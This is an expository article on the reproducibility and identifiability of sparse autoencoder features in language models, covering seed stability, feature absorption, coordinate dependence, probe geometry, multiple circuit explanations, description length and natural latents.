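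Features can also match because the SAEs started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, shared a seed. Earlier work had matched features between neighbouring layers in this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed.

### A stability score for each feature

A score for a whole dictionary doesn't tell a researcher which features to trust. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an entry with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

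stability = number of SAEs with a match / 95

A feature with matches in 57 SAEs has a stability of 0.6. Gerasimov and colleagues called features stable if they scored at least 0.95 and unstable if at most 0.05. The average score was about 0.75, but most features appeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions and the reconstruction of its activations much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They switched off random sets of features from each group, rebuilt the activations without them and let GPT-2 continue from the result. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable features). These results are averages over ordinary text, so they could miss an unstable feature that matters a great deal in a few unusual situations.

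Unstable features often respond to spelling, for example to words that begin with "Tor", whereas stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles, for example to "no longer" and similar expressions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable from their explanations alone in 88 of 100 cases.

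A control experiment suggests that the stable features reflect something GPT-2 learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic explanations of the random model's features could still score well, so a high-scoring explanation is weaker evidence that a feature reflects something learned than the feature's reappearance in other runs.

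Stability depended strongly on the type of SAE. The table compares SAEs with about 60 active entries per token. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. The ReLU SAE uses the sparsity penalty from the first section, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active entries.

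| SAE type | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, SAEs that explained more variance had fewer stable features. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent, partly because their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features that matched poorly. The two studies that found ReLU more consistent made the comparison on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia-160M with settings selected for consistency, so there is no general ranking of architectures yet.

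The effect of dictionary size also varies. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on several models and measured the share of unstable features.

| Model and layer | 16,384 entries | 32,768 entries | 65,536 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

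The Pythia row matches Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less, but in an early layer of GPT-2, instability fell as dictionary size increased. A consistency score for one layer and dictionary size therefore doesn't reliably predict the score for another layer or size.

### Different directions in the same subspace

An unstable feature may be missing from other runs because those runs divided the same part of activation space differently. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds the same pair turned by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each matched pair has a cosine of 0.71. At a threshold of 0.7, both features count as shared, and at 0.75 neither does, even though the two runs' directions span the same plane.

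Both dictionaries can rebuild the activation (0, 2). The first uses one entry with strength 2, and the second uses both of its entries with strength 1.41. The reverse is true for the activation (1.41, 1.41). If activations are spread evenly over the range that both dictionaries can describe, sparsity gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and the random seed may determine which one an SAE learns. This could happen whenever a model uses a two-dimensional feature, like the circle of weekdays, because an SAE has to describe the feature with single directions.

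Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable features from different runs on GPT-2 lie largely in the same lower-dimensional subspace. Unstable features effectively spanned about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features also accurately captured the unstable features from other runs.

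However, subspaces this large should overlap a good deal by chance. A 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space captures, on average, 65% of the squared length of a random direction. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run recognised them about equally well in other runs, which is more specific evidence than the overlap.

An experiment on artificial data shows that the proposed mechanism can work. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs nearly always recovered the other 80. The features the SAEs learned for the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs, although the runs agreed on the plane itself much better than chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises the same way.

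Anyone using such features may be safer relying on the subspace than on a single direction. A monitor could compute an activation's position in the plane from either dictionary, but the label on a single unstable entry would describe only one way of dividing the plane.

### Good reconstruction comes before agreement

A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off may stop too early. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes runs with limited computation in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised this similarity, but agreement about when features were active and what effects they had lagged behind.

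In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied TopK SAEs trained on a small modular-arithmetic transformer. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between the SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at an average cosine similarity of 0.73. This was 2.44 times the random baseline, which implies a baseline of about 0.30.

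Liu also found that SAEs of quite different sizes in Pythia-410M all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline when trained for long enough. Some of the disagreement between large dictionaries may therefore come from too little training. But more training doesn't remove all of it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features in GPT-2 fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

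An early rise in agreement can be misleading too. Liu found that restarting inactive entries during training raised the average cosine to 0.888 after ten passes, but the average then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. A researcher who compared dictionaries only at the tenth pass would have concluded that restarts made the features much more reproducible.

Tests on artificial data with known features show that SAEs can reconstruct data well even when most of their learned directions are wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs that reconstructed their data almost perfectly. None recovered the full set of true directions, and the typical learned direction had a cosine of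 only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true one. The SAEs could still reconstruct the data because they used about ten times as many active entries as it required. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even with a fixed dictionary, there can be more than one choice of active entries.

### Features that split or disappear

Changing the dictionary size can change what counts as one feature. A small dictionary may have one entry for mathematics where a larger one has separate entries for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE entries are not canonical units, which would form a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They found that a second SAE, trained on the entries of the first, could break them down into more specific parts, as Paulo and Belrose recount.

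In feature absorption, a general feature develops exceptions. An entry for words starting with S may be active on most such words but not on "short", because a more specific entry for "short" is active instead. The label "starts with S" then looks right on most examples but fails on particular words. The SAE introduces this failure of contextual stability. David Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of SAEs trained on language models.

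Sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "starts with S", (0, 1) for the rest of what the model represents about "short", and the activation for "short" is (3, 4). An SAE with these two directions needs both entries to rebuild the activation, with strengths 3 and 4 and a total activity of 7. If it instead learns (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for "short", it needs only that entry, at strength 5. This lowers a sparsity penalty, and a TopK SAE can use the freed active entry for another feature.

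*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* also traces splitting and merging to the training objective, so more data or better optimisation would not necessarily prevent them. But absorption is probably not the main reason different seeds produce different features. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds improves with training, whereas earlier work they cite found that absorption increases.

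Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a second penalty that looks at many activations together. For each entry i, it finds the entry j with the most similar decoder direction and adds

ρ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

to the quantity that training minimises, averaged over all entries. Here ρ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. The list zᵢ contains the strengths of entry i across a batch of activations, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

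Suppose a concept appears in two activations, with strengths 3 and 4. If one entry represents it both times, the norm of that entry's strengths is √(9 + 16) = 5. If two entries with the same direction represent it once each, their norms sum to 3 + 4 = 7. The ordinary sparsity penalty is 7 in both cases, so only the new penalty discourages the split. The new penalty also discourages the absorbed direction in the "short" example, because (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with "starts with S". The two original directions incur no such penalty because they are perpendicular.

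On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 entries and five seeds, the penalty reduced the average absorption score from 0.19 to 0.07 without worsening reconstruction. The splitting score fell from 1.10 to 1.04, which is within the margin of error. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had even less absorption (0.04) but slightly worse reconstruction. Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty works against splitting and absorption only under a condition on how strongly the general and specific features are active. The condition held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked.

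The "consistency" in C²R's name refers to consistency across activations within one SAE. None of the study's seven main metrics compares the dictionaries from different seeds. C²R may therefore make labels more reliable across inputs without making repeated searches find the same features.

### Does training for consistency reveal structure or impose it?

Dictionaries can easily be made to agree without revealing anything about the model. If a researcher gave every run the same random decoder directions and kept them fixed during training, the average cosine between runs would be exactly 1. Such an SAE might still do reasonably well by the usual standards. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs with partly random components scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

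Real methods restrict the search less severely, but some of their agreement may still come from the restriction. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) trains the entries in a fixed order and reports some improvement over Matryoshka SAEs. A fixed order can lead different runs to the same description when several are equally good, so their agreement doesn't show that this description matches the model better than the others. C²R could also remove a real distinction if the model represents two separate concepts along similar directions, a risk Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

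Artificial data provide the best evidence that agreement between runs can track how well they recover the true features. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 known features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs with 16 entries recovered them with an average cosine of 0.97, and agreement between runs rose along with recovery during training. ReLU SAEs scored 0.63, barely above the random baseline of about 0.6. But the TopK SAEs were given the correct numbers of entries and active features, which nobody knows for a language model.

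Agreement between runs tracked recovery of the true features less closely when the dictionary was the wrong size. With 160 entries for 80 true features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because recovery is scored on only the best 80 entries and agreement on all 160. With 80 entries for 800 true features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. Low agreement can therefore mean that the SAEs missed true features or that they have spare entries.

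For language models, Gerasimov and colleagues tried a method that does not change the training objective. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. It scored slightly higher on automatic interpretation (0.850 against 0.818) and slightly lower on two tests of targeted intervention. This favours the view that the shared features reflect real structure, since the SAE built from them performed about as well as an ordinary one and the original training did not reward agreement between runs.

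The further training, which optimized for reconstruction, also made some of the selected features less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues infer from this that less stable directions can help reconstruct activations. If so, a dictionary restricted to the most stable features would be easier to reproduce but would leave out part of what the activations contain.

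## Do features survive a change of formal description?

Repeated searches can agree because they share the same assumptions. The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had the same coordinates, dictionary size and limit on active entries, so any effect of those choices would appear in all 96 dictionaries. Agreement among them doesn't show that the features would reappear under a different formal description.

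If two descriptions rebuild a network's activations and predict its outputs equally well but list different features, the activations and outputs give no reason to prefer either list. The list a researcher reports then depends partly on choices made before the search.

Some of this dependence is harmless. Reordering a dictionary changes nothing of interest, nor does doubling a direction's length and halving its strengths. The objection matters when the choice of description changes the answer to a question about the model, such as whether it has a feature for "red" or whether two of its features are similar.

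### Colours and shapes, or four kinds of object

A hypothetical network receives pictures of cubes and eggs, each red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. One of its layers produces two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg.

The strengths in an SAE can't be negative, so a dictionary of properties needs four directions: (1, 0) for red, (−1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for cube and (0, −1) for egg. This dictionary rebuilds the activation for a red cube, (1, 1), as red plus cube. A dictionary of objects also has four directions of length 1, such as (0.71, 0.71) for "red cube", and it rebuilds the same activation from that one entry.

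| | Property dictionary | Object dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | Red, blue, cube, egg | Red cube, red egg, blue cube, blue egg |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active entries per picture | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength | 2 | 1.41 |

Both the sparsity penalty and a limit on the number of active entries favour the object dictionary. But a neuron in the next layer might depend only on the first number and determine whether the network outputs the word "red". Anyone who had written those weights by hand would say the network has two variables, colour and shape. An ordinary SAE's training objective doesn't include what later layers do with the activations, so it favours the object dictionary even when later layers use colour separately.

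The preference also depends on which pictures are used. Suppose a fraction p of them show an object's colour but hide its shape, which gives the activation (1, 0) or (−1, 0). For each of these pictures, the property dictionary needs one entry with strength 1, while the object dictionary needs two with strength 0.71 each. The average total strength over all the pictures is then 2 − p for properties and still 1.41 for objects, so the penalty favours properties once p exceeds about 0.59, even though the network's weights are the same.

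A larger dictionary can match the network's variables less closely. Real pictures differ in many small ways, and an SAE with as many entries as pictures could give each picture its own entry. It would reconstruct those pictures perfectly, using one active entry for each, but the dictionary would be useless for new pictures.

The object dictionary is still useful for testing the network on each kind of object separately, but its labels can mislead in new cases. If the network gave a green cube the activation (0, 1), "red cube" and "blue cube" would both be active, which would suggest a picture with two cubes.

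### Stretching the space

The two dictionaries above use the same coordinates. Changing the coordinates can alter the relations between features even if the features stay the same. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first number in every activation by 3, the directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and both have length √10, so their cosine is 0.8. The next layer's output stays the same if we divide its weights on the first number by 3.

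Comparisons of SAE dictionaries commonly use a threshold of 0.7, under which these two directions count as unrelated before the stretch and as the same feature after it. The stretch can also change which features an SAE learns. It triples any error in the first number, so that error contributes nine times as much to the squared reconstruction error. Training therefore pushes an SAE with few entries more strongly to represent whatever varies along that axis.

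A language model's last step permits many changes of formal description. The model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token, called its unembedding vector, and then converts the scores to probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that any invertible matrix can transform the unembedding vectors without changing the probabilities, provided that a matching matrix transforms the activations. Subtracting the same vector from every unembedding vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the scores for a given activation equally.

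Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same. For example, a researcher who regards every invertible linear change as harmless cannot also claim that two features are perpendicular, because some of these changes alter angles. The claim is consistent with allowing only rotations, which preserve angles.

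*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that rewarding only agreement between two representations' concepts gives no unique solution, because rotating both sets of concepts in the same way leaves the score unchanged. For example, two models that agree on colour and shape also agree on colour plus shape and colour minus shape. The paper adds a whitening constraint, which makes the concept readings uncorrelated and equally variable, and obtains the solution of canonical correlation analysis, a standard method. But rotating both sets together still satisfies this constraint, so agreement and whitening don't single out individual directions.

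### What the architecture rules out

One reply is that real networks can't compensate for every change of coordinates. Before a layer reads an activation, a transformer usually divides it by a measure of its size, often the square root of the average squared entry. This size is 1.58 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1). Stretching the first coordinate threefold turns them into (3, 2) and (6, 1), with sizes of 2.55 and 4.30. Normalising these and then undoing the stretch gives 0.62 times the original result for the first activation and 0.37 times for the second. The correction needed varies from one activation to the next, so no fixed set of weights can make it for all of them.

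A rotation does not change this measure of size, so later weights can still undo it. Cosines are therefore better defined in such a network than the stretching example suggests. Neurons that output max(0, s) allow fewer changes, because mixing their inputs changes which values the neurons set to zero. In general, the next layer can compensate only for reordering the neurons or rescaling each by a positive factor.

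This gives some support to the privileged bases hypothesis, the idea that individual neurons are special coordinates for encoding information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that most evidence for this hypothesis is indirect, such as unusually large values that line up with particular neurons.

Restricting the coordinates to those the architecture permits resolves only part of the objection. A cosine that stays the same under every permitted change of coordinates may still measure something irrelevant to the network, since later layers can be insensitive to a direction along which activations vary a lot. The property and object dictionaries also use the same coordinates, so the restriction gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

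### A measure taken from the vocabulary

Another reply is to derive the measure of length and angle from the model itself. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) ask what cosine similarity and projection mean in a model's representation space. They estimate a concept's direction by taking pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen", and averaging the differences between their unembedding vectors. They then look for a measure that makes two concepts' directions perpendicular whenever the concepts are causally separable, meaning that each can vary without the other, as a noun's language and gender can.

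Their answer is the causal inner product, which *Concepts Whisper* (2026) writes as

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

Here u and v are two directions, and Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, which measures how widely they spread in each direction. Dividing by this spread gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary more.

This cancels the stretch in the earlier example. Suppose the unembedding vectors originally had a variance of 1 in both directions. The stretch raises the variance along the first axis to 9, so the product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) becomes 3 × 3/9 − 1 × 1 = 0, and the directions are perpendicular again. Any invertible linear change of the unembedding vectors cancels in the same way. Park and colleagues also use the measure to connect reading with steering, by building both probes and steering vectors from the same word pairs.

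The choice of measure can change the features an SAE finds. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained SAEs on unembedding vectors with and without whitening them by this method. Without whitening, the features were completely different and had no apparent coherent meaning. For the word "Queen", the two most active top-level features both responded to spellings of "king". This evidence consists of examples rather than a score, but it clearly shows that the features depend on the measure. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the whitened features, because features can make more sense to people without being more important to the model.

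Finding that concepts are represented by perpendicular directions is also less informative than it seems. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that this pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so a test for this pattern needs a null baseline.

The causal inner product also involves a choice, because *Concepts Whisper* calculates Σ for a chosen set of tokens, and a different set could give different angles between the same concepts. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which compares concept directions across languages. The inner product removes the dependence on coordinates where the model reads its vocabulary, but extending it to a middle layer requires also assuming that the vocabulary's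 geometry is relevant there.

### Why reading and writing directions differ

Even in fixed coordinates, a feature can have more than one direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's representation vector, which contributes to the activation when the feature is present, from its probe vector, whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength. The probe vector should have a dot product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector and 0 with every other feature's. A feature's two vectors don't have to point in the same direction.

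In the first section's example, reading along the French direction gave a false positive for an English recipe. If the layer contains only the French and cooking features, separate probe vectors solve the problem.

| Feature | Representation vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| In French | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |
| About cooking | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |

A French recipe with strength 1 for French and 2 for cooking has the activation (2.6, 0.8). The French probe gives 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and the cooking probe gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. Both probes recover the strengths exactly, although each probe vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with its representation vector.

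Two common ways of fitting a probe can return these two vectors from the same data. Suppose a researcher has labelled texts as about cooking or not, and French varies widely and independently of the label. Subtracting the average activation of the other texts from that of the cooking texts gives the direction of the representation vector, (1, 0), because French contributes equally to both averages and cancels. Logistic regression looks for the direction that best separates the two groups. This is the direction of the probe vector, (1, −0.75), because variation in French doesn't change an activation's component along it.

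Braun's steering vectors were average differences, while Lampinen and colleagues tested a factuality probe fitted by logistic regression. Neither method is wrong, and a low cosine between the two kinds of vector would not by itself show that they represent different concepts.

The difference can be far larger than in this example. Take a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1, with one vector c for each feature and two extra vectors, p and q. Then give each feature i the vectors

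aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q

where a is the representation vector and b the probe vector. Every probe reads its own feature exactly and ignores the others. But the representation and probe vectors of one feature have a cosine of 0.1, while the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of 0.9. A researcher who compared only representation vectors would conclude that all the features were nearly identical. In their Proposition 9, Garg and colleagues prove that similar arrangements work with almost perpendicular vectors, so the features can greatly outnumber the dimensions, at the cost of small errors.

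Their Proposition 11 limits how strange the geometry can be. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, and the error in every reading is below ε, then the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least

(1 − ε)/γ²

Every vector in the example has length √10, so the limit is 0.1, which the example just reaches. If no vector is longer than 1 and the errors are tiny, the two vectors almost coincide and the vectors of different features are nearly perpendicular. SAEs usually fix the length of their decoder vectors but not their encoder vectors, so both conditions need checking. Garg and colleagues suggest that an SAE's encoder and decoder vectors correspond to probe and representation vectors. If so, neither would be a feature's single "true" direction.

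The dot products between probe and representation vectors also stay the same when the coordinates change. Stretching the first axis by 3 turns the cooking feature's representation vector into (3, 0) and its probe vector into (0.33, −0.75), but their dot product is still 1. Features can therefore be compared by how strongly one feature's probe responds to another's representation vector, a measure that, unlike the ordinary cosine, doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

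The number of dimensions a layer needs also depends on the type of probe. With linear probes, it grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, while with non-linear decoding it can grow roughly in proportion to that number. A layer could therefore represent features linearly even though no set of linear probes can read them accurately.

### Many explanations of one network

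The same problem affects explanations of a whole computation, in which the features are the variables of an algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to allow an extensive search for explanations. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. A neuron can have several valid interpretations, depending on which of its values count as "true". For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, with an average of about 536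 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. They tested each candidate location with interchange interventions, which replace the activation there with the one from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With just two algorithms for XOR, they found 159 ways of matching variables to neurons that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

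As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. The same algorithm in different neurons counts as a separate explanation, so these figures overstate how many algorithms fit. But they also leave out some explanations. For example, the search that began with circuits excluded those with gates that span several neurons.

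Language models might have fewer explanations than their size suggests, because they perform many tasks at once. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, and did not clearly change after that. Still, the last few layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring simple or sparse explanations did not narrow them to one in their experiments. They say a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control the network.

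### When the map can be anything

Finding an algorithm's variables in a network becomes trivial if the researcher may transform the activations in any way. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some one-to-one transformation of the activations makes the two match, with perfect results on interchange interventions.

The main assumption is that different inputs always give different activations, so an activation is enough to identify its input. A sufficiently flexible map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input, computes the value the algorithm's variable should have, and, after an intervention, selects an activation that makes the network produce the required answer. The other assumptions are that the inputs are countable, as texts are; that every output is reachable from every layer; that the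 algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers; and that the network solves the task.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the last assumption isn't necessary. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse. They trained a reversible neural network to map the model's activations to this variable. The match was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size they tested, although those models had learned nothing.

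In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps aligned much worse with two of the algorithms in the third layer than in earlier layers. This suggested that the relevant variables were hard to manipulate there, but non-linear maps worked almost equally well in every layer. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about where information lies in the same network by changing only the type of map.

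### Does limiting the map help?

One answer is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers do. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, success with linear maps rose during training along with the model's own performance, while a flexible eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. This makes the linear results look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that these maps too can learn part of the task.

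Testing on new inputs gives a better reason to reject a lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed. This test doesn't assume that the network encodes everything linearly, since a curved map that worked on unfamiliar names and sentence patterns would pass. Researchers can also use it to check contextual stability, by fitting the map in one region and testing it in another.

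Limiting the maps answers the objection that any algorithm can match any network, but it doesn't show that only one description is right. The property and object dictionaries are both linear, and so is the stretch that changed a cosine from 0 to 0.8. Méloux and colleagues used simple maps between individual neurons and logic gates, and still found thousands of explanations.

### Choosing the shortest description

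A researcher can also choose by description length, counting the bits needed to write down the activations instead of the number of active entries. Common values get shorter codes than rare ones. A value with probability P takes −log₂P bits, so a value that occurs half the time takes 1 bit and one that occurs once in 32 times takes 5.

Comparing description lengths can decide between equally sparse choices of active entries. Suppose a dictionary contains the vectors f, g and h, where h = g − 3f. The activation f + g then also equals 4f + h, and both descriptions have two active entries. If f has strength 1 in half the cases where it is active and strength 4 in one case out of 32, and the rest of each description takes the same number of bits, the description f + g is 4 bits shorter.

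For the red and blue cubes and eggs, the two descriptions are equally long. Colour and shape take 1 bit each, and naming one of four equally common objects takes 2 bits. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, each picture takes about 8.6 bits under either description. But the property dictionary has 40 entries and the object dictionary has 400, so including the bits needed to specify the dictionary favours properties. This is an improvement on the sparsity penalty, which would still favour objects.

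If colour and shape are correlated, the result can change again. Suppose 45% of the pictures show red cubes, 45% blue eggs, 5% red eggs and 5% blue cubes. Naming the object then takes about 1.47 bits on average, while coding colour and shape separately still takes 2. Both dictionaries have four entries, so the object dictionary gives the shorter total description, even if the next layer uses only colour. To account for the next layer, the researcher would have to include that layer's rules in the description.

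Description length also depends on the code and on how precisely it records each number. At a fixed precision, stretching one axis by a factor of 3 adds about 1.6 bits to the record of each activation's coordinate on that axis. Using description length addresses the complaint that sparsity is an arbitrary way to choose between equally accurate descriptions, but which description is shortest still depends on the data, the precision and how much of the network the description covers.

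### Concepts that any description must contain

A different approach is to look for concepts that every adequate description must contain in some form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them with a latent variable, a quantity that neither observes directly. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable Bob uses. Hers must meet two conditions:

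- **Mediation.** Once the variable is known, X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

For instance, the bias of a die approximately satisfies both conditions for two batches of 500 rolls. The two batches give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and once the bias is known, one batch doesn't help predict the other.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The guarantee holds because Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, so it must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's variable is part of that shared information because it satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, and the guarantee has to cover those cases.

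The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median, then does the same again. Knowing one batch of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other batch's median. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

For language models, X₁ and X₂ could be the two halves of a text. Either half is usually enough to identify the language, so "in French" approximately satisfies redundancy. It doesn't satisfy mediation, because the halves also share a topic and a style. But the first part of the argument needs only redundancy on Alice's side, so anything that accounts for all the information the halves share must determine whether the text is in French. This is good reason to think "in French" is not just a product of one formal description. The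 argument is much weaker for "factual", because one half may give no evidence of a false sentence in the other.

The conditions determine the information in a concept but not how to divide that information into features. If X₁ and X₂ are two clear photographs of the same object, either one reveals its colour and shape. The pair of properties is then a natural latent, and so is the type of object, because each determines the other. If X₁ and X₂ are instead two small patches of the object's surface, they reveal its colour but not its shape, and colour alone is the natural latent. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the observations before the theorem applies, and that choice can favour properties or objects.

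A natural latent may also not exist. Suppose two yes/no measurements agree 80% of the time. Neither determines the other, so the only quantity that can be computed exactly from either one alone is a constant, which doesn't explain why they tend to agree.

Even when a natural latent exists, the translation between two descriptions can be as complicated as the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. An activation that preserves the whole text determines whether the text is in French, but so does the text itself. Natural latents therefore address the worry that two descriptions of the same data might have no concepts in common. They don't show that a network represents such a concept as a direction, or that later layers use it.

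## Are features parts of the network or useful summaries of it?

Two descriptions of a network can contain the same concepts but divide them into different features. Realists hold that the network has one definite set of features that researchers can discover. On the pattern view, a feature is real if it compresses and predicts what the network does, even if other features also do this. Pragmatists judge features only by how useful they are.

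The choice affects what researchers do when two SAEs produce different features. A realist has to find out which one is wrong, or whether both are. Someone with a pattern view may keep both, and a pragmatist tests which is better at a task such as detecting lies.

### The case for realism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features with subatomic particles, which physicists had to infer from their effects. In their view, a trained network already contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations on learned representations. They argue that this explanation is unique, so a researcher's account of the network can be right or wrong. An account is faithful if it closely predicts the network's activations at each layer, not just the final output.

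Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their main argument from the philosophy of science. Physical theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. They apply this reasoning twice. First, networks perform well on unseen data, which would be a strange coincidence if their internal variables corresponded to nothing in the world. Second, when a researcher's explanation predicts the activations layer by layer and passes tests by intervention, that success would be a strange coincidence if the network worked in some other way.

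The first step gives good reason to think that networks capture some structure in the world, but not that this structure is a list of features. The second step depends on how many wrong explanations would also succeed. Suppose one of 100 candidates is right and certain to pass a test, and each of the other 99 has a 5% chance of passing. About five wrong candidates will pass, so a candidate that passes has only about a 17% chance of being right. In the small networks that Méloux and colleagues searched, thousands of explanations passed every test.

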